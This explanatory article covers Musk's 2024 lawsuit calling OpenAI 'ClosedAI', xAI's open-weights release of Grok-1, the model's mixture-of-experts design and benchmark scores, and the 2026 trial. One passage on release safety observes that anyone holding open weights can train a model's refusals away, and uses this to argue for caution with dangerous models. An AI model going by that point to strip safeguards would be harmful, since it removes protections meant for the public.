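# Musk's release of Grok-1's weights and his charge that OpenAI had become "ClosedAI"

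## What led Musk to release Grok-1 in March 2024?

On 17 March 2024 the artificial-intelligence company xAI published the weights of Grok-1, the large language model behind its chatbot Grok, for anyone to download, run and alter. Elon Musk had founded xAI the year before. Seventeen days before the release, he had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He had helped to start OpenAI and accused it of abandoning the openness in its name. Between the lawsuit and the release, he offered to drop the case if OpenAI renamed itself "ClosedAI".

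### OpenAI, xAI and Grok

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Musk and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, were its first co-chairs, and Greg Brockman was its chief technology officer. Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which opened the lawsuit, says that he named the laboratory, helped recruit its first scientists and gave it more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020. Musk stepped down as co-chair in February 2018. A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, and in September 2020 it licensed its GPT-3 model exclusively to Microsoft, the subsidiary's biggest investor.

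Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and that November the company introduced Grok to a limited number of testers in the United States. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) named Grok-1 as the model behind the chatbot, and advertised that Grok had live access to posts on X, Musk's social network, and would answer "spicy" questions that other systems refuse. Musk told his followers they would need to subscribe to X Premium+, at $16 a month, to get Grok (Fortune, 2023). Subscribers received it in December.

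Grok was a closed product, and nobody outside xAI could download the model. The company's announcement gave Grok-1's scores on standard tests and the size of an earlier prototype, 33 billion parameters, but not the size of Grok-1 itself. Grok was also limited to paying subscribers, as The Hindu pointed out, while OpenAI offered a weaker version of ChatGPT for free.

### Weights and "open source"

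A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the model's artificial neurons act on one another. The developer produces the weights by training, in which a program works through huge amounts of text, predicting what comes next and adjusting the numbers a little each time to improve its predictions. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and modify it by training it further. Everyone else has to send questions to the developer's servers, on terms and at a price the developer sets.

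xAI published Grok-1 as a base model, which is what the first long round of training produces. A base model can continue a text, but its developers have not yet tuned it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The published model was therefore not the assistant that X subscribers had been talking to.

Musk had noticed that "open source" is an awkward term for releasing a model's weights. In November 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he asked what the "source" of a model even is, when the thing one would publish is a "giant file of numbers". He said that there are few lines of code, and that most of the software work goes into selecting the data and separating the good from the junk. The source code of an ordinary program is the text its programmers write and edit, so publishing it under a free license puts outsiders in roughly the same position as those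 programmers. A company that publishes only weights releases a working product but keeps back most of what went into making it. The accurate name for such a release is "open weights", whatever its license.

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, tried to settle the matter with a definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights and other parameters, the complete code used to process and filter the data and to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release data that it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, but must still describe where that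 data came from and how it was selected and labelled.

Most well-known downloadable models fall short of this definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists the systems on which volunteers tested it. Pythia, OLMo and T5 were among the few that passed, while Grok, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The organisation adds that these results are not certifications. It would also be unfair to judge a March 2024 release by a definition that was finished later. When Musk promised to "open source" Grok, the phrase had no agreed meaning for AI. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Shows a Little Self-Awareness, Says Grok Is Going Open Source* warned that it could cover anything from every line of code to a few key details. Musk used the phrase to mean open weights, as much of the press did and still does.

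### The complaint of 29 February 2024

Musk's lawyers filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February. It makes five claims, the first for breach of contract, and nearly all of it depends on what Musk called the Founding Agreement. Musk alleged that he, Altman and Brockman agreed in 2015 that the new laboratory would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with human-like ability across a wide variety of tasks) for the benefit of humanity. He said they also agreed that it would be open-source, subject only to safety considerations, and "would not keep its technology closed and secret for proprietary commercial ...".

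He attached no contract of that name. His written evidence on openness was OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, in which the company pledged that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This is much weaker than the promise he alleged, because "seek to" and "when applicable" let the directors keep a given model private, for reasons the certificate does not limit to safety. Musk also relied on a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed that a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk replied, "Agree on all". The lines he quoted from the email do not mention publishing code or models.

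Musk based his claim of breach on how OpenAI had released each GPT model. OpenAI released the code and the trained model for the first GPT in 2018, and later the full version of GPT-2, although it had acknowledged that people could adapt GPT-2 for misuse. For GPT-3, in 2020, it published a paper that Musk described as detailed enough for others to build similar models. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published neither the code nor a description of the internal design, which Musk called "a complete secret" to everyone but OpenAI and, he believed, Microsoft. He said OpenAI had not disclosed the model's architecture, hardware, training method or amount of computation. He also objected to the "paywall", since customers paid for GPT-4 by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. He alleged that OpenAI kept the design secret mainly for commercial reasons.

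Musk dated OpenAI's breach to 2023, but he did not claim that it had released GPT-3 itself. He could point to a paper describing the model, and OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to it the same year. In his lawsuit, he therefore seems to have used openness to mean published weights in some years and a published description in others, and he never defined "open-source" in the complaint.

Musk wrote that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, the largest technology company in the world. Microsoft had built GPT-4 into its Office software and had gained an observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected Musk's claim the next day in a memo to staff, writing that the company was independent and competed directly with Microsoft, according to *OpenAI 'categorically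 disagrees' with Elon Musk's lawsuit against it* (Metz, 2024). Kwon suggested that the suit might stem from Musk's regret at no longer being involved.

Musk asked the court to make OpenAI continue what he called its "long-standing practice" of sharing its research and technology with the public. He also wanted an order barring the defendants from using OpenAI's assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or any other particular party. Finally, he sought a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI, because Microsoft's license covered only technology short of AGI. The wording of the first request leaves unclear whether OpenAI would have had to publish GPT-4's weights or only a thorough paper. The court never decided this, because Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, keeping the right to file again (Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, 2024).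 A later suit failed at trial in 2026.

Musk did not mention xAI or Grok in the complaint. When he filed it, his own company had been selling access to a closed model for about three months.

### From the suit to the release

OpenAI replied on 5 March with a blog post and old emails, which showed Musk backing a for-profit structure. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) took their headline, *OpenAI pushes back on Musk after lawsuit*, from the company's complaint that he "sued us when we started making meaningful progress". On openness, The Hindu reported that OpenAI said it already gave people "broad access" to powerful AI and pointed to the free version of ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of daily users. This answered a somewhat different charge, because free access to ChatGPT doesn't let anyone inspect or modify the model.

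On 6 March, Musk replied to OpenAI's post on X, "Change your name to ClosedAI and I will drop the lawsuit," and then added, "OpenAI needs to stop living a lie." NDTV reported that he also posted a photograph of Altman wearing a guest badge, which he had doctored to read "ClosedAI" beside OpenAI's logo. The settlement offer was hardly serious, since a new name would have given him nothing he had asked the court for, but it summarized his grievance accurately enough. In his complaint, he had called GPT-4 "the opposite of 'open AI'" and cited commentators on the irony of a "Closed, For-Profit AI".

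The obvious reply was that Grok was closed too. Five days later, on 11 March, Musk posted: "This week, @xAI will open source Grok." He did not say what xAI would publish or under what license. When someone commented that OpenAI should do the same, he answered "OpenAI is a lie", Paige McNamee of the business site Capital Brief reported. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral noted that Meta and the French company Mistral already offered models for download, and that Google had released one called Gemma.

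Musk had favored open sourcing before he sued OpenAI, so the lawsuit explains the timing of Grok-1's release better than the idea behind it. In the November podcast he told Lex Fridman that he was "generally in favor of open sourcing", perhaps with a delay of six months or so. In the same conversation he complained that the "open" in OpenAI's name was supposed to mean open source, and that the company was now "closed source for maximum profit". xAI finished the first round of Grok-1's training in October 2023, so a release in March fell within that delay. But xAI had not promised to release the weights when it introduced Grok, and the public commitment came eleven days after the suit.

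Fortune (2024) reported on 12 March that OpenAI's lawyers had argued in court that the suit was "frivolous" and "incoherent" and that the Founding Agreement was a fiction.

The release followed on Sunday 17 March. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), a short technical notice, announces the release of the base-model weights and architecture of a 314-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0, a permissive license that allows commercial use, and points readers to instructions for running it. It gives no reason for the release and does not mention OpenAI or the lawsuit. Kate Conger and Cade Metz of the New York Times, in *In latest AI war escalation, Elon Musk releases chatbot code*, called the release "the latest volley" between Musk and OpenAI, and VentureBeat judged that it gave Musk a helpful position in his lawsuit.

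They had good grounds, but these came from the timing of the release and Musk's own posts on X. He added another post after the release, when the official ChatGPT account replied "stole my whole joke" to Grok's post about it. According to DailyAI's *Elon Musk's xAI open sources its LLM Grok-1* (2024), Musk wrote back, "Tell us more about the 'Open' part of OpenAI".

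## What did xAI release, and how useful was it?

On 17 March 2024, xAI published Grok-1's weights as they stood in October 2023, at the end of the model's first round of training. It also released a description of the architecture (the layout of the model's layers and connections) and a short program for loading and running the model. The Apache license covered both xAI's code and the weights. xAI did not release the training data, the training code, or the tuned version that answered subscribers' questions on X.

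xAI disclosed almost nothing about the training data. On the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (2024) that all anyone knew was that xAI had used "a large amount of text data". xAI's November model card for the chatbot's version was only slightly more informative, mentioning text from the internet up to the third quarter of 2023 and material from the company's "AI Tutors", who gave the model feedback. BTW Media noted that xAI described its training software only as a "custom" stack.

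The newsletter Data Phoenix found this secrecy odd in a company whose owner was accusing OpenAI of a lack of transparency. It compared Grok-1 with OLMo, a much smaller model that the Allen Institute for AI had recently published together with its training data, training code and training measurements. The comparison is fair, and it shows that a developer could publish all of these. Data Phoenix also complained that the release had no connection to live posts on X, one of the chatbot's selling points. This complaint is weaker, because a model's weights cannot contain a live feed. The chatbot got its current information from separate search tools, and anyone running Grok-1 could attach their own.

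### How Grok-1 works, and what it takes to run

Grok-1 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's parallel sub-networks, or experts. The model turns each token into a list of 6,144 numbers and passes the list through 64 layers. In each layer, a step called attention first adds information from the preceding text. A router, which is a small set of weights, then scores the layer's eight experts for that token. The two experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. Each layer has its own router and its own eight experts. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each of the 131,072 tokens that could come next.

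In symbols, if *x* is the list of numbers that reaches the experts and *E*ₙ(*x*) is the output of expert *n*, the experts together produce

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*₈*E*₈(*x*)

where the *g*s are the router's scores and the router sets all but two of them to zero.

Nearly all of the model consists of experts. According to Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, each expert has three grids of weights measuring 6,144 by 32,768, which makes about 604 million weights. Eight experts in each of 64 layers come to about 309 billion, out of a total that xAI gives as 314 billion. With two experts in eight at work, about a quarter of the weights, or some 79 billion, act on any one token. (The true figure is a little higher, because the weights outside the experts act on every token.)

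This means Grok-1 does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model a quarter of its size. The design doesn't save memory, though, because all eight experts in every layer have to be loaded. The router picks the experts only when a token arrives, and the next token may need different ones.

Grok-1's 314 billion weights take up 314 gigabytes at one byte each, or 628 at the more usual two bytes. xAI published the one-byte version, a 318-gigabyte download, and Willison estimated that it would need about 320 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors. The A100, a standard data-center processor at the time, had up to 80 gigabytes. Four A100s could hold the weights but would leave no memory for computation, so in practice users needed a server with eight, or 640 gigabytes. *Inferencing with Grok-1 on AMD GPUs*, a post on the chipmaker AMD's ROCm Blogs, estimates that the two-byte version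 needs roughly the same amount. Few people outside companies and well-equipped laboratories had such a machine.

Those who did have one found the supplied program slow. xAI had warned that its handling of the experts was "not efficient", and said it had chosen a simple method so that people could check that the model worked correctly without writing specialized processor code. Eight days after the release, the software company HPC-AI Tech announced in *314 Billion Parameter Grok-1 Inference Accelerated by 3.8x* (2024) a version for PyTorch, the toolkit most researchers use, that ran nearly four times as fast on a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors.

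Modifying the model was also feasible, at least on a small scale. *Hands-on Training and Inference with Grok 300B*, from the Chinese model-sharing platform ModelScope, describes tuning Grok-1 on about 10,000 Chinese examples to write a question for a given passage and answer. The tuning took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs. ModelScope trained a small set of additional weights, left the original ones unchanged, and kept much of the model in the server's ordinary memory. Each GPU therefore needed only 21 gigabytes of memory, so the tuning should in theory work on high-end gaming cards.

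### How good was it?

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research center, ran one of the first independent tests of Grok-1. In *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024) report testing it on three of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. They tried only three because the example code was so slow. They put five solved examples before each question and compared Grok-1 with earlier open models, including Mixtral, a mixture of experts from Mistral with about a seventh as many weights.

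They also measured toxicity. They gave the models text openings that tend to draw out offensive continuations, then scored what the models wrote with Perspective API, an automatic tool. Higher scores are worse.

| Model | High school mathematics | College mathematics | Global facts | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 39.6% | 41% | 44% | 0.355 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.5% | 46% | 51% | 0.378 |
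| Llama 2 70B | 35.6% | 40% | 48% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | – | – | 0.255 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | – | 0.222 |

Asif and colleagues called the results "underwhelming" for a model that needs so much hardware, and concluded that Grok-1 fell short of the best open models. Their results are too weak to support the second conclusion. The college mathematics and global facts tests have only 100 questions each, so a score near 45% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7. Mixtral's leads of 5 and 7 points could easily be due to chance. Both models answered the same questions, which reduces the error somewhat, but probably not enough to matter. In high school mathematics, with 270 questions, Grok-1 beat Mixtral by three answers. Over all three subjects, Grok-1 answered 192 of 470 questions correctly, compared with 201 for Mixtral and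 184 for Llama 2.

The scores are too close to rank the three models. They do support the milder complaint, since Grok-1 is nearly seven times the size of Mixtral but showed no clear advantage over it. That result covers only three subjects, two of them in mathematics, where every model in the table scored much closer to the 25% expected from guessing than to a good mark.

The toxicity result is harder to interpret because OpenAI had tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to avoid offensive output, while Grok-1 had received no such tuning. Asif and colleagues mention this caveat, but they also suggest that the toxicity may be intentional, because xAI advertised Grok's "rebellious streak". That seems unlikely, because xAI was advertising the chatbot, and the published weights date from before Grok-1 was tuned to be one. Mixtral, which scored slightly worse, is a more useful comparison.

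The scores xAI published in November 2023 are much broader. xAI reported that Grok-1 scored 73% on the whole of MMLU, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 70% and Llama 2 at 68.9%, but behind Claude 2 at 75% and GPT-4 at 86.4%. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, Grok-1 got 63.2%, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67% for GPT-4. xAI admitted that it could not rule out having accidentally trained on some of the test questions. It therefore also graded the models by hand on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics that was published after xAI had collected its training data. Grok-1 got 59%, Claude 2 got 55% and GPT-4 got 68%.

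The exam is a sensible check, but it was small and xAI graded it. It is also unclear whether any of these scores apply to the model xAI released. According to the model card, xAI had tuned the November model with feedback from people and from an earlier Grok, and the company never said whether the scores came from the tuned model or from the base model it later published. If they roughly hold for both, Grok-1 was somewhat better than GPT-3.5, clearly worse than GPT-4, and about level with the best open models of early 2024.

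Newer open-weights models soon overtook Grok-1. On 27 March, ten days after the release, the data company Databricks launched DBRX, an open-weights mixture of experts with 132 billion weights, 36 billion of them active on any token. In Databricks' *Introducing DBRX*, the tuned version scores 73.7% on MMLU, 70.1% on HumanEval and 66.9% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 73.0%, 63.2% and 62.9% for Grok-1. Databricks took the Grok-1 figures from xAI because, it said, the weights had been released in an incompatible format and it could not run its full set of tests on them. The MMLU gap is negligible, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a lead of 7 points there is not decisive either. But DBRX matched Grok-1 at about 40% of the size, which mattered more to anyone paying for the hardware. Llama 3, which Meta released on 18 April, had a clearer lead. Meta reported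 82% on MMLU for the tuned version with 70 billion weights.

### What people did with the weights

Grok-1 got a lot of attention at first. It reached the top of the list of trending projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to HPC-AI Tech. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced that it would tune Grok-1 for conversational search and offer it to paying users, according to Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch report. Perplexity does not seem to have released that product. A year later, in March 2025, someone on X asked its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, whether Grok was coming to Perplexity "at all", and he answered "Hopefully so", according to Business Today's *Perplexity AI integration with Grok soon?* (2025).

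Hardware makers had more use for Grok-1, because running such a large model showed what their machines could do. AMD wrote that few systems could run Grok-1 at two bytes per weight on a single server, and that systems with its own MI300X processors were among them. Dell Technologies' *Running Grok-1 on JAX with Multiple GPUs* (2024) demonstrated the model on a Dell server with the same AMD chips. NVIDIA included Grok-1 in a set of speed tests for data centers, some of which run on more than 2,000 processors. Its Grok-1 test trains a model with the same design on made-up data for 50 steps. Because the test measures speed, it needs the published architecture but not the weights xAI trained.

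Developers built few models from Grok-1, and demand for those was low. AMD's *grok-1-FP8-KV*, a compressed version on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had 107 downloads in the month before the page was archived. A count for one variant is weak evidence of how often people downloaded the original. Still, a company that wanted an open model for a product could by then choose a smaller one that worked better and was already tuned.

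The weights were useful in a different way to researchers who study how models work inside, for whom a model's age and rank matter less. Lo and colleagues, for example, examined the experts in Grok-1, Mixtral and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they could not have done through a chat window. The word "expert" suggests that each sub-network has its own specialty, such as law or chemistry, and they wanted to know whether the experts really differ from one another.

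Lo and colleagues first compared the experts' weights, using a measure on which identical sets score 1 and unrelated ones score 0. Mixtral's experts mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.4, while Grok-1's were close to zero. Then they fed the models a short piece of text, had every expert process each token, including the experts the router had not chosen, and compared the outputs. Grok-1's experts produced very similar outputs despite their different weights. Lo and colleagues guess that each expert is so large that it learned a bit of everything. If so, Grok-1 stored many of the same abilities several times, which would fit its modest scores for its size, although the study did not test that connection.

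Grok-1 was also an exception to one of the study's main findings. In Mixtral, and less clearly in DeepSeek's model, the router tends to pick the experts whose outputs are largest in magnitude. Grok-1's router does not, and over longer texts the relationship tended to be reversed. Including Grok-1 was therefore useful, because it showed that the pattern is less general than Mixtral alone would suggest. But when Lo and colleagues repeated their experiments on larger collections of encyclopedia text, mathematics and code, they used only the other two models because they lacked the computing power to include Grok-1.

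Hobbyists have tried smaller experiments. In *Running experiment*, a Hugging Face user called rmems reduced the experts' weights in the first of Grok-1's 64 layers to three possible values, to see whether the router would still choose the same experts. The router chose the same experts every time, as it had to, because it makes its choice before the experts in that layer run. Any damage would show up in the next layer.

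### Was it safe to release?

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and has advised xAI on safety since 2023 for a $1 salary and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography. He defended the release in a post on X, saying he thought its benefits outweighed its risks. He wrote that Grok-1 did not pose severe risks of helping people make biological or cyber weapons, and that wider access would spread language models through society faster, so people would work out the consequences sooner and be better prepared for more capable systems.

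He was very probably right about the danger. By xAI's own figures, Grok-1 was well below GPT-4, which the public had been using for a year, and models of similar ability were already free to download. xAI published no tests of biological or cyber risk with the weights, so readers had to trust his judgment or form their own from the general scores. The benefit was probably small for much the same reasons. Few people could run a model that needed a server with eight data-center processors, and people could already practice on Llama 2 and Mixtral.

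The argument also works only for a weak model. Society can learn from its mistakes with a new technology as long as those mistakes do little harm. If a model could give real help to someone making a pathogen, the first mistake might be a catastrophe, and the developer could not take the weights back. The developer also could not rely on training the model to refuse, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Hendrycks's two points are therefore linked, since faster spread counts in favor of a release only if the model is not dangerous. A developer has to establish that again for each new model.

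Hendrycks has since co-authored *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which addresses the harder case of increasingly capable open models and lists 16 unsolved technical problems in managing their risks. The paper also calls for openness about research methods and evaluations as well as weights. However, when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had published no safety tests for that model or for earlier versions. Hendrycks denied that xAI had done no testing, but outsiders could not check the results.

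## Was the release a matter of principle or a tactic against OpenAI?

Sam Altman suggested that the release was a tactic. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said that Grok "had not open sourced anything" until people pointed out that this was "a little bit hypocritical", and that Musk then announced a release for "this week". He added that he didn't think "open source versus not is what this is really about" for Musk. Musk made the announcement on 11 March 2024 and xAI published the weights on 17 March, so Altman was speaking between those dates.

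Altman, a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, admitted that he didn't know Musk's real motives. He said Musk had expected OpenAI to fail, had wanted total control to turn it around, and had left when the others wouldn't agree to that or to a merger with Tesla. Publishing models plays no part in this account of their quarrel. Altman also saw Musk's offer to drop the suit if OpenAI renamed itself "ClosedAI" as a sign of how serious Musk was about the suit. Fridman, a friend of both men, didn't think the suit was legally serious either. He saw it as a way to make a point about AGI and the company in the lead.

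### What the release cost Musk

Altman had the order of events right, since Musk promised the release only after he had sued. xAI also gave up little by releasing the weights. They were five months old, and on 28 March, eleven days after publishing them, xAI announced Grok-1.5, whose weights it did not release. The download left out the tuned chatbot that X subscribers were paying for, and it gave rivals little they could not already get for free. Musk himself had wondered what anyone would do with such a file in a November 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

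xAI gave up little by releasing Grok-1, but that doesn't prove the motive was tactical. Any company that opens its models after a delay will be giving away old ones, however sincere it is. Still, Musk could have best shown his sincerity by publishing something xAI still needed.

### What Musk had said before

Musk's complaints about OpenAI's secrecy are older than xAI. When OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft in September 2020, he wrote on Twitter that this seemed like "the opposite of open". In February 2023 he wrote that OpenAI had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company" effectively controlled by Microsoft, which was not what he had intended. According to a timeline OpenAI later published, he started xAI the following month, so the 2023 post could be read as a competitor's attack, but the 2020 post is harder to explain that way.

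Musk's November 2023 interview with Fridman is better evidence of principle than his complaints about OpenAI's secrecy, which didn't commit him to publishing anything. In the interview he spoke about what developers in general should do. Asked whether open-sourcing could stop one company from dominating AGI, Musk first said that powerful AI needs so much computing that nobody could run AGI on a PC in the basement, "at least not yet". He then said he was biased towards open-sourcing, perhaps with a delay of about six months. He hedged this heavily and promised nothing about Grok, but he said it nearly four months before he sued OpenAI, when he had no charge of hypocrisy to answer.

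A release six months after Grok's launch in early November would have come in early May, about seven weeks later than the actual one. It is impossible to know whether Musk would have released the weights without the suit.

In the same interview he praised Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. He said X publishes all the code and data, so anyone can independently recreate any note and would notice interference. That is much more open than xAI was with Grok-1, whose training code and data it withheld. Musk evidently understood the difference, and he had accepted this greater openness for a feature he wasn't selling.

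The license is some evidence that Musk acted on principle. Apache 2.0 gives everyone, including OpenAI, perpetual and irrevocable copyright permissions. xAI could stop publishing models, but it could not withdraw this one from people who followed the terms. Meta's Llama 2 license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Musk could have chosen similar terms and still attracted publicity, although a restricted release would have exposed him to more of the mockery he was trying to end.

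The most likely explanation is that Musk favored releasing older models, and that the lawsuit determined when he released Grok-1 and how much he publicized it. Outsiders got the same rights whatever his motive was, but his motive matters more for predicting whether xAI would release weights again once doing so no longer helped him in his dispute with OpenAI.

### Did OpenAI's mission require openness?

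"ClosedAI" is a serious accusation only if OpenAI owed the public openness. OpenAI (2024) denied this in its reply of 5 March 2024, saying that "Elon understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI." Its evidence was an email to Musk from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails* dates the email to 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch.

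Sutskever wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to its goal. He said the "Open" in the company's name "means that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built ..."

Musk replied, "Yup".

OpenAI ended the quotation there, in the middle of a sentence. VentureBeat gave the rest, in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruiting. This is awkward for both sides because Sutskever was describing openness to Musk as partly a way to attract staff, a much less noble motive than the public had been led to expect, and Musk did not object.

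The email Musk agreed with appears at greater length in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. Sutskever was responding to an article that warned that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. His case for becoming less open was therefore mainly about safety.

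The exchange is strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI's founders had all promised to publish whatever they built. Within weeks of the launch, Musk knew that Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, regarded openness as temporary, and he agreed. The exchange is much weaker evidence that Musk accepted secrecy for commercial reasons. He answered a long email with one word, so we can't tell which parts he had considered, and nothing in the exchange concerns selling access to a model or licensing one to Microsoft. Musk's complaint allowed an exception to openness for safety, so he could say "yup" to Sutskever and still object to what OpenAI did later.

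But Musk's argument about Microsoft's license undercut his argument about openness. The license argument required GPT-4 to be AGI, and he asked the court to rule that it was. If so, then by Sutskever's reasoning OpenAI should have stopped sharing. Musk's argument about openness is stronger if GPT-4 was an ordinary commercial product.

OpenAI's public position on openness had changed since its founding. When it launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, it cited both safety and "the competitive landscape" as reasons for withholding the model's design. So Musk was right that commercial rivalry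 had become one of OpenAI's reasons for secrecy.

When Fridman asked what "open" meant, Altman said that with hindsight "I'd pick a different name". To him, the important kind of openness was putting powerful tools in people's hands for free or at low cost, and he thought OpenAI should open-source some things and not others. This is close to Sutskever's definition from 2016, and it suits OpenAI's interests because the company doesn't open-source its best models.

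On balance, the founders meant AI to benefit everyone, and openness was one way of getting there. In the May 2015 email that opens the compiled archive, Altman proposed no publishing policy. He thought that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's "ClosedAI" jab is a fair comment on OpenAI's name and how it introduced itself, but it does not show that OpenAI broke a commitment to publish its strongest models.

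### Khosla and Andreessen

The lawsuit had also led two venture capitalists to argue about whether anyone should publish powerful models. Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, reported their quarrel on 4 March, a week before Musk promised to release Grok. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI in 2019, defended Altman and attributed the suit to "sour grapes". Marc Andreessen, whose firm had backed the open-weights developer Mistral, accused Khosla of "lobbying to ban open source".

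Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He considered AI even more serious for national security than the atomic bomb. He argued that the United States was in a technological and economic war with China and should not give its work away.

Andreessen replied by taking the comparison literally. If AI were like the bomb, he wrote, OpenAI should be vetting and watching its staff as a weapons laboratory would, and working in hardened buildings. Because it was doing none of this, he argued, one should assume that China was already taking whatever it wanted from American laboratories. Secrecy would then keep models from the American public but not from the Chinese government. Andreessen himself didn't accept the comparison, because he regarded AI as mathematics rather than a weapon.

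Andreessen found a real weakness in Khosla's position, but poor security at the laboratories is at least as good a reason to improve security as to publish the models. Stealing a model also takes effort and may fail, while anyone can download a published one. Khosla's analogy is also loose because a country that stole the design of a bomb still had to produce the uranium or plutonium, which was the hardest part. Someone who downloads a model's weights needs only computers to run it. Releasing a truly dangerous model would therefore be worse than Khosla's comparison implies. But not every model is dangerous, and Grok-1 was a long way from anything that would have worried a weapons laboratory.

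Musk partly answers Khosla with his remark about the PC in the basement, since most people can't afford the hardware that advanced models need. But the expense wouldn't stop a government that can afford it, which was Khosla's concern.

The two investors had money on opposite sides, so neither was neutral. Still, Khosla's argument is relevant to Musk's charge because it offers a reason other than profit for keeping a model closed. If Khosla was right about the danger, a nonprofit devoted to humanity would also have had to keep its best models secret.

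### The trial

Musk withdrew his first suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. Openness had become a minor part of the case by the time it reached a jury. His remaining claims were that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone.

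When OpenAI countersued in April 2025, it described Musk's litigation as part of a "relentless" campaign that also included attacks in the press, posts to his 200 million followers and a "sham bid" for its assets (OpenAI, 2025). It said that he wanted the lead in AI for himself and not for humanity, as Altman had already argued on the podcast.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, raised openness with the jury. The Ringer (2026) reported that he told jurors to keep asking themselves whether OpenAI had a charitable mission to "develop safe AI open-sourced for the good of humanity". He compared OpenAI to a museum whose shop had sold the Picassos to buyers who locked them away. William Savitt, for OpenAI, replied that Musk was suing because he "didn't get his way". Time (2026) quoted him telling the jury, "It's too late now to gin up something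 to harm a competitor."

Over several hours of cross-examination, Savitt suggested that Musk worried about safety mostly when somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He questioned Musk about the "yup" email, then asked whether xAI had open-sourced its own advanced versions of Grok. "No, but it will," Musk answered, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a copy of The Verge's live coverage. The local news site Piedmont Exedra also reported Musk's testimony that xAI was a for-profit business and had not open-sourced its most current models.

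The admission hurt Musk's image more than his legal case. xAI had never been a charity, so keeping Grok closed did not breach a charitable trust, as he accused Altman of doing. But the admission showed that, two years after releasing Grok-1's weights, he was treating his best models much as OpenAI treated GPT-4. His answer is consistent with the delayed release he had favored in 2023, but he gave no release date.

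As further evidence about motive, Savitt cited a February 2025 offer by Musk and a group of for-profit investors to buy OpenAI's assets, and implied that the buyers would have run them for profit. He also asked about a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing giant AI models. Musk had signed it at about the time he was setting up xAI, which he had not disclosed. Musk called the letter "just an open, non-binding letter".

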